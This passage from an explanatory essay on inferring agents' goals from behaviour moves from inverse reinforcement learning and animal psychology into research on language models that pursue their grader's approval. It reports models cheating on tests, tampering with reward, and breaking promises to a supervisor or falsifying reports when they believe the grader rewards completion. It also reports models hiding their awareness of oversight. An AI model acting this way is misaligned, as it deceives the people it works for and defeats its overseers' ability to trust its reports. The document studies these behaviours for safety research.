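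No number of experiments can rule out the possibility that an agent wants nothing, because an indifferent agent could happen to make all the same choices. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to work only for agents that aren't indifferent. In practice, an experimenter also can't build every possible environment, so they propose a method that chooses the available environment expected to reveal the most about the agent's goal.

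Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that choose partly at random because they value variety in their own choices. They assume that the observer knows the strength of this preference, λ. They proved that every reward function consistent with the agent's policy has the form:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

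Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and v can be any list of numbers, one for each state. The observer can measure the first term, but one policy gives no information about v, the value the agent places on its future. The alley has three states and two actions, so there are six unknown rewards. The two probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only three independent numbers, which leaves three unknowns, one for each state.

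A second environment has its own policy and its own unknown v, but all six rewards must be the same. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments are different enough, observing the agent in both determines the rewards up to one constant added to all of them. Observing the agent with two different discount rates also works, because it separates what the agent wants now from what it expects later. The known randomness provides a unit of measurement, so their method also recovers the scale of the rewards, which Amin and Singh's cannot. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores another way to narrow the set of possible rewards, by assuming that the reward function has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.

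Psychologists already run experiments of this kind. When they give a rat free pellets to see whether it keeps pressing a lever, they change the effect of pressing but not the pellets. But the proofs require the agent to learn how each new world works and then choose well in it, and a rat that presses out of habit doesn't do this.

### Agents that may be irrational

If an observer doesn't know how well an agent chooses, almost any goal could explain its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts: a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and looks for a pair that produces it:

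p(R) = policy

They give three simple pairs that fit any policy. For a rat that presses a lever, they are:

- The rat is rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does, which here is pressing.
- The rat is anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by its own standards, and it gets a reward of −1 for pressing.
- The rat wants nothing, and its planner produces pressing whatever the reward function is.

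The same method works on more sensible explanations. If the data fit a rat that wants pellets and is fairly good at getting them, they also fit a rat that hates pellets and is equally good at getting them.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help. Suppose a rat presses a lever less for food pellets after an experimenter makes it ill when it eats them. The usual explanation is that the rat now finds the pellets repellent. But an anti-rational rat, which acts against its own preferences, would also press less if the illness had made it love pellets, and it would refuse a pellet offered as a test. Psychologists reject this explanation because they assume that illness makes food less attractive and that animals eat what they like. Both assumptions are very reasonable, but neither comes from the rat's behaviour alone.

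Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't rule out the strange explanations here, although scientists usually reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward function produces the policy in one short step, by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three strange pairs are almost as simple as possible because they consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, and reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs.

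A goal may often give a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of actions, but strange pairs of planner and goal can use that short description too. For a chess program, "it looks for moves that win" is shorter than a table of its move in every position. Yet a program with no goal, whose planner plays whatever a program looking for winning moves would play, is hardly more complicated than one whose goal is to win.

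Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is probably much more complex than the strange ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include many such facts and settle questions on which people disagree, such as which choices in a gambling puzzle are rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The strange pairs are proven to be simple, but the proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in most ordinary languages.

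Their result matters in practice for a machine that tries to help people by working out what they want. If any reward function might be correct, then whatever the machine does, it could fall short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function.

### Assumptions about bias

People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are making mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. An algorithm that infers goals from behaviour would need some too.

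Methods for inferring goals from behaviour most commonly assume that people are rational apart from random mistakes. This works badly when mistakes are systematic. A beginner at chess who loses a piece to the same trap in every game would seem, under this assumption, to want to lose it, because random errors would not keep favouring the same bad move.

Another approach is to assume that the agent has a particular bias and infer its strength along with the agent's preferences. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for biases such as planning only a few steps ahead and giving too much weight to the immediate future. Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every night and turns it off every morning to stay in bed. The person's preferences appear to change twice a day if the observer assumes rationality. An observer who allows for a bias towards the immediate future can infer that the person may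 always want to get up early but give in to the temptation to stay in bed.

A goal inferred from behaviour is only as reliable as the assumptions made about the agent's biases. Suppose someone sets an alarm but stays in bed. An observer who assumes the person is weak-willed would infer that they wanted to get up, but they might have set the alarm to please a partner and never intended to get up. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. They illustrate one approach, but leave the search for a minimal set of assumptions to later work.

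### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An agent can also choose badly because it is mistaken about the world. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it believes. A rat that runs to the left end of an alley may want food and believe the food is there, or want to avoid food and believe the food is on the right. An experimenter can easily be wrong about what an animal knows, as with the thirsty rats that ignored sugar water until they had tasted it while thirsty.

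Even if the rat is rational, its choices may reveal only a combination of its beliefs and wants. A press is worth 5 to the rat if it thinks the press has a 50% chance of producing a pellet worth 10, or a 10% chance of producing one worth 50. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs another choice in which the same pellet comes with a chance the rat already knows.

Inverse rational control, a method that Zhengwei Wu, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues described in 2020, tries to infer what an animal wants and believes together. It assumes that the animal acts rationally according to its own picture of the task, which may be wrong. The researcher defines a range of possible pictures and reward functions by adjusting numbers such as how often a food box refills and how much effort it takes to open one. For each setting of these numbers, a computer works out how an animal with those beliefs and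 rewards would best behave. It then finds the setting that makes the recorded observations and actions most probable. The method also estimates what the animal believed at each moment, such as how likely a box was to contain food.

Wu, Pitkow and colleagues tested the method on simulated animals that foraged imperfectly because they misunderstood the task, and it recovered both their mistaken beliefs and their reward functions. However, the simulated animals' behaviour fit one of the explanations the method considered, and a real animal's might not. For example, an animal that left a box early out of habit would appear to hold a false belief about how the box refills.

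Most methods assume that the researcher knows how the animal divides the world into situations. Nadav Amir, Yael Niv and Angela Langdon proposed in 2023 that this division depends on the animal's goals, just as a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible and a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. They used this idea to infer the goals of rats that made choices based on odours. On this view, a rat that cares only about the size of a reward might treat large drops of liquid on the left and right as the same result. A researcher who records them as different results could mistake some of the rat's consistent choices for random ones.

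Both methods give useful answers by limiting the explanations they consider. How well they work on a real animal depends on whether those limits are right, and fitting the animal's behaviour can't fully establish that.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

When several explanations fit an agent's behaviour, some conclusions may still hold under all of them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an observer can predict about an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its model of the world. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the result is. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

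In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The observer sees the patient's blood pressure and whether the patient gets well. Getting well gives a utility of 1. A new group of patients then arrives who also take a second drug, which improves blood pressure. Two models of the world make the same predictions about everything the observer has seen but different predictions about these new patients.

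| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already improved | B | B | B |
| 2 | Not improved | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Not improved | A | B | A |
| 4 | Already improved | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Not improved | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. With the drug, the first model predicts that A will work for 20% and B for 80%, while the second predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with the first model would keep prescribing B, and one with the second would switch to A. Both AIs would want patients to get well, and they would have behaved identically so far.

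Types 1 and 4, which make up 40% of patients, already had the improved blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. B works for both types and A for only one, which puts B ahead by 0.2 on average across all patients. Nobody has seen the other 60% with improved blood pressure. The AI's possible beliefs about them range from A working for all of them and B for none, which puts B behind by 0.4 overall, to the opposite, which puts B ahead by 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

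If 90% of the original patients had already had improved blood pressure and B had still been ahead by 0.2, the range would have been 0.1 to 0.3, so the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose B. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to a new setting if the agent has often met similar conditions before. For changes like this one, which set a variable to a known value, Bellot and colleagues proved that their limits are as narrow as the data allow. Watching the agent in several settings can narrow them further.

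At the other extreme, the agent might learn that something about the world has changed without learning how. Its past behaviour then provably doesn't rule out any choice. Behaviour alone also can't establish some beliefs. For example, no record of an AI's decisions about patients could prove that it believes those decisions are unfair, in the sense that a patient would have done better or worse as a member of a different group.

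In all these results, the observer sees the utility and assumes that the AI's goal is to maximise it, so the only uncertainty is about the AI's model of the world. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the measured one. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the patient measures as healthy, B could be behind by as much as 0.64. If nothing connects them, B could be behind by 1, the largest possible difference, and the observer has learned nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will choose.

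### Training that fits two goals

Someone who trains an agent by rewarding its behaviour faces the same problem, because the rewarded behaviour may fit more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Training is ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same best policies in every situation that training includes. The game in which the coin was always at the far right is close to this, since going right and getting the coin earned the same reward.

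Behaviour in training can fit two different goals even when every training label is correct. For example, a program might learn to judge whether pieces of code contain errors, with its answers checked by a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The program would get full marks whether it learned to report if the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals would lead to different answers when the program later meets code with an error too subtle for the engineer to notice.

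Friedl and colleagues proved a lemma about training methods that could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that sometimes leads to very different behaviour, such a method may produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal in new situations. The short proof is that an agent pursuing the other goal also performs optimally in training, so the method could produce it.

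The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how often it will. Real training methods produce some agents more often than others that do equally well. The maze agents usually followed an object's shape more than its colour, and researchers could use this consistent bias to predict what a new agent would pursue. Those predictions relied on knowing how the agents were made, which nobody could have learned by watching one of them go to a red cross.

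## How can we test whether a language model is pursuing its grader's approval?

Researchers can change what a language model believes about its own training and see whether it then acts differently, which they couldn't do with the maze agents. This test is worth doing because developers now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a grader, such as a set of automatic tests or a second model, scores each attempt.

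A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader earn the same reward as long as the developers and the grader want the same thing. The same ambiguity arises with the program that could be either reporting errors in code or predicting what an engineer would say. The two models would behave differently only where they believed the grader and the developers wanted different things.

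In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built an experiment around such conflicts. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can also be a test's scoring process or a monitor that watches the model in use. An agent that collects plenty of reward without representing its grader, a possibility Turner stressed, is not reward-seeking under this definition. A model may seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats.

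### What models write about their graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they mention a grader in it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a version of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. A user asked it for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

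Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked this kind of reasoning through part of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). "Metagaming" is their word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task as presented. It became more common during training, both in tests of engineering skill and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the tests of intended behaviour, the model explicitly suspected that it was facing such a test in 2% of attempts at first and 20.6% later, although this stage of training included no tasks of that kind. Metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also developed its own terms, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it.

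A model could work out what its grader wants and then do something else. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, a model answers a survey in private, then gives a copy of its answers to a safety board, which may refuse the model an upgrade if it seems too interested in power. o3 reasoned more about hidden oversight as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

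A model can also act on a belief about its grader without stating that belief. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of attempts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

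This makes it hard to tell whether later training has solved the problem. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in 54.9% of attempts late in o3's reinforcement learning and in 2.7% with the released model, which had been trained further. Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have become honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write about oversight. In another test, which set an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. A participant in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concluded that safety training had "definitely not completely undone" the drive towards reward, and thought the biggest open question was how much of that drive it had removed and how much it had only masked.

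### Why cheating doesn't settle the question

Cheating on a test doesn't prove that a model is pursuing its grader's approval, though it can suggest that the model puts the score ahead of the task. The model may have learned one particular trick without any idea of a grader. For example, it might mark every difficult test to be skipped because this worked in training, much as a well-trained rat may press a lever out of habit. A lack of cheating doesn't rule out the goal either, because a model that wants approval above all has no need to cheat when honest work will earn it.

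In an early experiment in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues looked for a more deliberate kind of cheating by giving language models artificial opportunities to tamper with their own reward. According to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven of those. The experiment showed that language models could tamper with their reward, but they did so too rarely, and in conditions too contrived, to indicate what they usually pursued.

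Cheating has since become much more common. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to uncover a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Uncovering the tests is harder to explain as a fixed trick than skipping them. Still, we can't tell from a record of cheating what the model would have done if it had believed that the grader wanted something else.

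### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Telling a model what its grader wants is the simplest test, but capable models often recognise it as one. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model decided to follow the users' stated preference over the grader's because it thought the real graders would reward that choice, so it looked loyal to the users even though it was seeking reward.

To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues gave models extra training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if some claim were true. Earlier research had found that a model trained this way tends to treat the claim as something it knows. The documents described what a grader rewarded but never described AI models acting on that information, because the model being trained might have imitated those models.

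The claims concerned three harmless choices of programming style. The first was whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with a step-by-step loop. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop immediately. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

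At first, the experimenters described only one party's preference at a time, and the method failed. They tested a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, using documents about a European law that required comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions because it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that served its users might write whatever the grader rewarded because it assumed the users would like it too.

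The final version therefore set the grader against a rival with the opposite preference. The rival was the users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented European law, which served as a comparison because a model has little reason to care about it. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader preferred comprehensions and the users preferred loops. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The experimenters then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

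gap = rate of comprehensions (grader prefers them, users prefer loops) − rate of comprehensions (grader prefers loops, users prefer them)

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points, so the model tends to side with the grader. If the rates were reversed, the gap would be −40 and the model would tend to side with the users. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, however often it wrote comprehensions. The extra training may make comprehensions more common in general, but this should affect both copies and largely cancel out.

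When a model already does something nearly all the time, a strong effect can look small in percentage points. The experimenters therefore compared tasks using the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, and a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, so the second rise is slightly larger on this scale.

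### Checking the method on models with known loyalties

No one knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the experimenters first built three models for which they did know. They started from gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, and told it to act on behalf of the users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim. They then trained on the results to produce one model for each party.

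On short Python tasks, the method identified all three loyalties. The model trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over the users. The results were less clear for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, since gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before the training and other checks showed that this model had learned its loyalty least well. The training had at least moved its gaps towards the users. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the check, because a failure of the method would have looked much the same. A loyalty instilled with a small amount of extra training may also be shallower than one that develops over a long course of reinforcement learning.

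Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning provided an independent check. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, had learned to get the reward on programming tasks by altering the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

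The invented documents did not mention altering tests. Learning only to alter tests would not explain why gpt-oss-120b changed how it wrote lists, so it seems to have acquired a more general tendency to give graders what they want. Its training to cheat may not be the whole cause, however, because Højmark and colleagues compared it with the original model, not with one given the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was impossible.

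### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of o3, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. All four came from a stage meant to improve its abilities, and none had had any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, each in a different way, to cover every pair of parties and every choice of style in both directions.

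Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever rival the grader faced. Gaps between pairs of rivals, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to anyone described in them, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on some tasks, such as the short Python problems, but small or uncertain on others, and the experimenters don't know why.

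They also tried the method on honesty, using only the earliest and latest checkpoints. In the new documents, a rule conflicted with finishing a task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to edit a program. To get access to the editing tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

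| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise differ between the two beliefs by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The experimenters chose one of the late checkpoint's attempts as an illustration. In it, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, which would fail if it kept its word, and decided to make the promise and break it.

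The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the extra training as it did after being trained to believe that the grader rewarded completion, so we should not conclude that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour much more. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

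Even the 9% may not be good news, because the leadership in that condition supposedly wanted the task finished, so a model that kept its promise was still siding with the grader. The late checkpoint was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and it might stop being honest if that belief changed. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator.

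### What the gap leaves open

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. They don't apply directly to the released model, which had further training. The gap also reflects only the parties the experimenters chose to compare. A model might favour the grader over the users and still give more weight to something the experimenters left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

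Random variation between training runs seems to be a smaller problem. When the experimenters ran one condition five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions at the end of training was between 82% and 86% in every run. But any two of the runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents might have produced more variation.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Models could often recall the documents when asked directly, but not always during a complicated task. A model that pursued its grader's approval but didn't recall what the grader supposedly preferred would show no gap. The behaviour of the thirsty rats that ignored sugar water was misleading in a similar way.

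The method may also stop working on more capable models. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a forum version of the work, one of the experimenters expected future models to be better at noticing that the documents were false, and thought developers could probably train even today's models to detect implanted beliefs.

Finally, the test cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. A schemer trying to avoid retraining would follow the grader's preferences as closely as a model whose final goal was high scores.

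The test resembles the contingency tests used on animals more than the devaluation tests. Free pellets change what a rat's pressing achieves but leave the pellets as good as before. Similarly, the invented documents change which action brings approval but not how much approval is worth. The comparison isn't exact, because the rat must discover the change through experience, while the model learns it from documents before the test begins. A model that changes its style has therefore combined a belief about the grader with some reason to please it, but the test does not show what that reason is.

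A devaluation test would have to make approval worthless. Documents could describe a grader that still scores every answer, but whose scores nobody reads or uses for training. A model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining should then stop following the grader's preferences, while a model that valued high scores for their own sake should continue. This would work only if the models believed the documents, and a cautious schemer might keep following the grader's preferences in case the documents were false.

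### Models that follow a visible payoff

Models in everyday use can often see how their success is measured, so they may not need any hidden beliefs about a grader. A model that runs part of a business, for instance, might see its account balance or sales figures. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, studied what happens when models can see such a figure during reinforcement learning. They trained the models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment of tasks about money.

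The trained models pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, including in kinds of task they had not trained on. When Che and Wu changed which behaviour the display rewarded, the models changed their behaviour to match. Models trained without a display remained honest.

Training on tasks unrelated to safety still affected safety. When a display showed a payoff for an unsafe action, a trained model gave up the safe action it otherwise always took. It went back to the safe action when Che and Wu hid the display. The effect appeared in models of different sizes and families.

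MoneyWorld is artificial, and Che and Wu found this behaviour in models for which following the display had earned reward in training. The experiment doesn't establish how often ordinary training has the same effect, but it illustrates how a model could seem entirely safe when no score is visible and pursue a score when one is.

### Reflexes or pursuit?

In 2026, an essay by a pseudonymous blogger started a dispute over whether pursuit of a grader's approval also explains how models misbehave in ordinary use. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a record rate, but the blogger, who uses several of the most capable models for programming, used Sol almost every day and could not remember seeing it cheat. Sol was very useful, whereas a model that treated every request as a graded test would be nearly useless, because it would waste much of its effort looking for answer keys that did not exist.

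To explain this, the blogger distinguished between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its present situation, while pursuit changes as the model learns more about what will be rewarded. This is similar to the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions in animals.

The blogger's main example of a reflex was the stock phrases that many models overuse, presumably because other models that acted as judges in training had rated them highly. When a user tells a model that these phrases are annoying, it may agree, and even explain well why they don't work on this user, but then keep using them. A model that was trying to please the user, or even a judge who cared about the user's reaction, should stop. By contrast, a model that breaks into a computer system to find the answers to a test has to detect when one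 method fails and try another, which no reflex could do.

The blogger hypothesizes that nearly all the faults people see in everyday use are reflexes, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly when a situation looks like a graded test, with a definite task and a way of scoring it. In the blogger's own experience, models that received a numerical score after each attempt became fixated on raising it and found worthless ways to do so. The results were much better when the blogger gave them the scoring criteria as a general guide, without any scores. Che and Wu's models behaved similarly when the display was hidden.

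One of the contrastive test's experimenters replied that the blogger's view was empirically wrong and predicted the behaviour of successive models poorly. The test, designed to find out whether models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, had found that they do. The experimenter also thought the blogger relied too much on personal experience, since other heavy users reported that models cheated fairly regularly in routine programming. The blogger had been impressed by Sol's skill at designing software, which seemed too hard to grade for training to have rewarded it directly. The experimenter answered that developers probably do reward it, by having other models grade the designs.

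The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. The blogger was already convinced that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, and had cited the contrastive test as evidence. The blogger also accepted that people who use models differently may see more cheating. The experimenter thought it reasonable to claim that the mix of reflex and pursuit depends on the situation, but felt the essay gave the impression of a much stronger claim. The experimenter also conceded that "metagaming" was a loose concept and that current tools for studying these questions were crude.

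Work at Anthropic supports the more limited claim. Researchers there trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied collection of real cheats. The model did whatever it believed would earn a high reward on the current task, even if this was harmful or deceptive. But it seemed to behave well when nothing suggested it was being graded, or when the rewarded action was also the right one.

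Anthropic's tests of another model, which a reader quoted in the discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, suggest that behaviour that looks like a reflex may depend partly on a representation of the grader. When the researchers suppressed internal activity that represented being graded, the model earned less reward in training environments, but the main change in its behaviour was the loss of some habits of style and presentation. The activity was weaker in ordinary use. However, making the training tasks look more like ordinary use could change some of these habits considerably while reducing the activity only a little, so awareness of grading can't be the whole explanation.

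A reader of the blogger's essay pointed out that graded tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while everyday programming mostly involves shorter turns and frequent guidance from a person. The long periods without supervision, rather than the appearance of a score, might therefore cause the cheating. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving models the same task with and without a visible score, and with and without regular checks by a person.

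Researchers could also run the contrastive test on ordinary requests that show no sign of a test or a score. A reflex would produce the same behaviour in both copies of the model, whereas if the model were flexibly pursuing approval, each copy would act on its own belief about the grader. If the copies behaved alike, the researchers would still have to check that the model had remembered the documents while it was working.

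## Is a goal a fact about the agent or a way of describing it?

The working definition of a goal describes a pattern in an agent's choices, which change with the value of an outcome and the way to reach it. Some philosophers think having a goal is just having such a pattern. Others think a goal is a state inside the agent, and the pattern is only a sign of it. The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. If a goal is an internal state, examining the brain or network could show that a very successful prediction was based on a mistake about the agent's goal.

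### Goals as successful predictions

The best-known defence of the first view is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts, or assume that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. Or we can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, where we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. According to Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires.

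In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and repeats aloud that her caller is coming home early with the boss for dinner. She asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. Martians who could track every particle might make the same prediction, but only by calculating details such as each touch of the brakes. Dennett argues that they would still have missed something real, because countless different movements of particles would have led to the same dinner. He holds that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it works is an objective matter.

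One worry is that we can describe anything as having a goal. Dennett imagines a lectern that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and therefore never moves. He rules it out because the description predicts nothing that we didn't already know. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds a broken thermostat whose goal is to set every room to 20°C and a rock whose goal is to roll downhill. Its reply to Dennett is, in effect, that whether such a description is useful depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. An engineer doesn't need to think about what a thermostat wants, but someone who knows nothing about wiring might find it helpful.

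Jonathan Bennett agreed with Dennett about most of this but wanted a stricter condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed that we should explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal covers a set of episodes that no simpler explanation covers. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One trigger and one movement explain every case, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. But if an animal responds to many different sights, sounds and smells that have only one thing in common, that each offers a way to get food, we need the idea of getting food to describe what it does.

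### Goals as internal causes

Dennett compares the opposing view, realism, to diagnosing a virus. Observers may guess well from the outside, but whether someone has the virus depends on what is inside them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) is a recent statement of realism. It defines having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that directs behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. Heyes and Dickinson, who are also realists, say that no realist view will be credible until somebody can specify when to reject an explanation based on beliefs and desires. Their criteria for lever pressing were an attempt to do this.

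Dennett accepts that something inside an agent causes its behaviour. He thinks it is beyond doubt that behaviour shows the pattern, but he treats this as separate from the claim that the brain contains a matching structure, with a distinct state for each belief. He thinks some version of the second claim will probably prove true, but that nobody should take it for granted.

A goal might also explain behaviour without being an extra cause. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, imagines a physiologist who can predict an animal's movements almost perfectly as a predator approaches. The physiologist expects it to run to a tree and make climbing movements, but can't say whether it will escape, since a slightly weaker grip would mean a fall. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can't say whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will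 do something to improve its chances, which the physiologist can't.

### Griffin, Dennett and the study of animals

Dennett and the zoologist Donald Griffin both encouraged researchers who studied animal behaviour to write about what animals believe and want. In the 1980s those researchers often saw Dennett as Griffin's ally, but Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, showed that the two had little in common. She wrote that, if asked why we should say that an animal has a belief, Griffin would probably answer "Because it is true", whereas Dennett would say that it is sometimes useful.

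Griffin thought that many animals were conscious and that their conscious thoughts caused their behaviour. He was impressed, for example, by caddis fly larvae, which build cases from overlapping pieces of leaf. If somebody trims the front of a case smooth, the larva cuts pieces of a new shape to restore the staggered edge. For Dennett, a description in terms of beliefs and wants is more like an engineer's specification. It sets out what information the animal can use, but others have to explain how the animal uses it.

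Heyes mainly complained that neither Griffin nor Dennett gave researchers a workable way to tell when such descriptions are unwarranted. Griffin relied on resemblance to conscious human activity, but people see intentions even in films of moving triangles and circles. Dennett offered two guidelines, which can conflict. Bees, for example, remove dead bees from the hive. One guideline supports saying that they want to avoid disease, because natural selection has shaped this behaviour. The other is to prefer a mechanical explanation where we have one, and the bees are responding to oleic acid from the corpse. Dennett chose the acid explanation in this case but gave no general rule for such choices. Bennett's condition would supply one, and it would favour the same explanation here because a single chemical accounts for all the removals.

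### A thermostat and two rats

Dennett attributes a few very thin beliefs and desires to a thermostat. They are thin partly because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment, so little about the device ties its goal to heat. Bennett would attribute none to it, because one kind of input always produces one kind of output.

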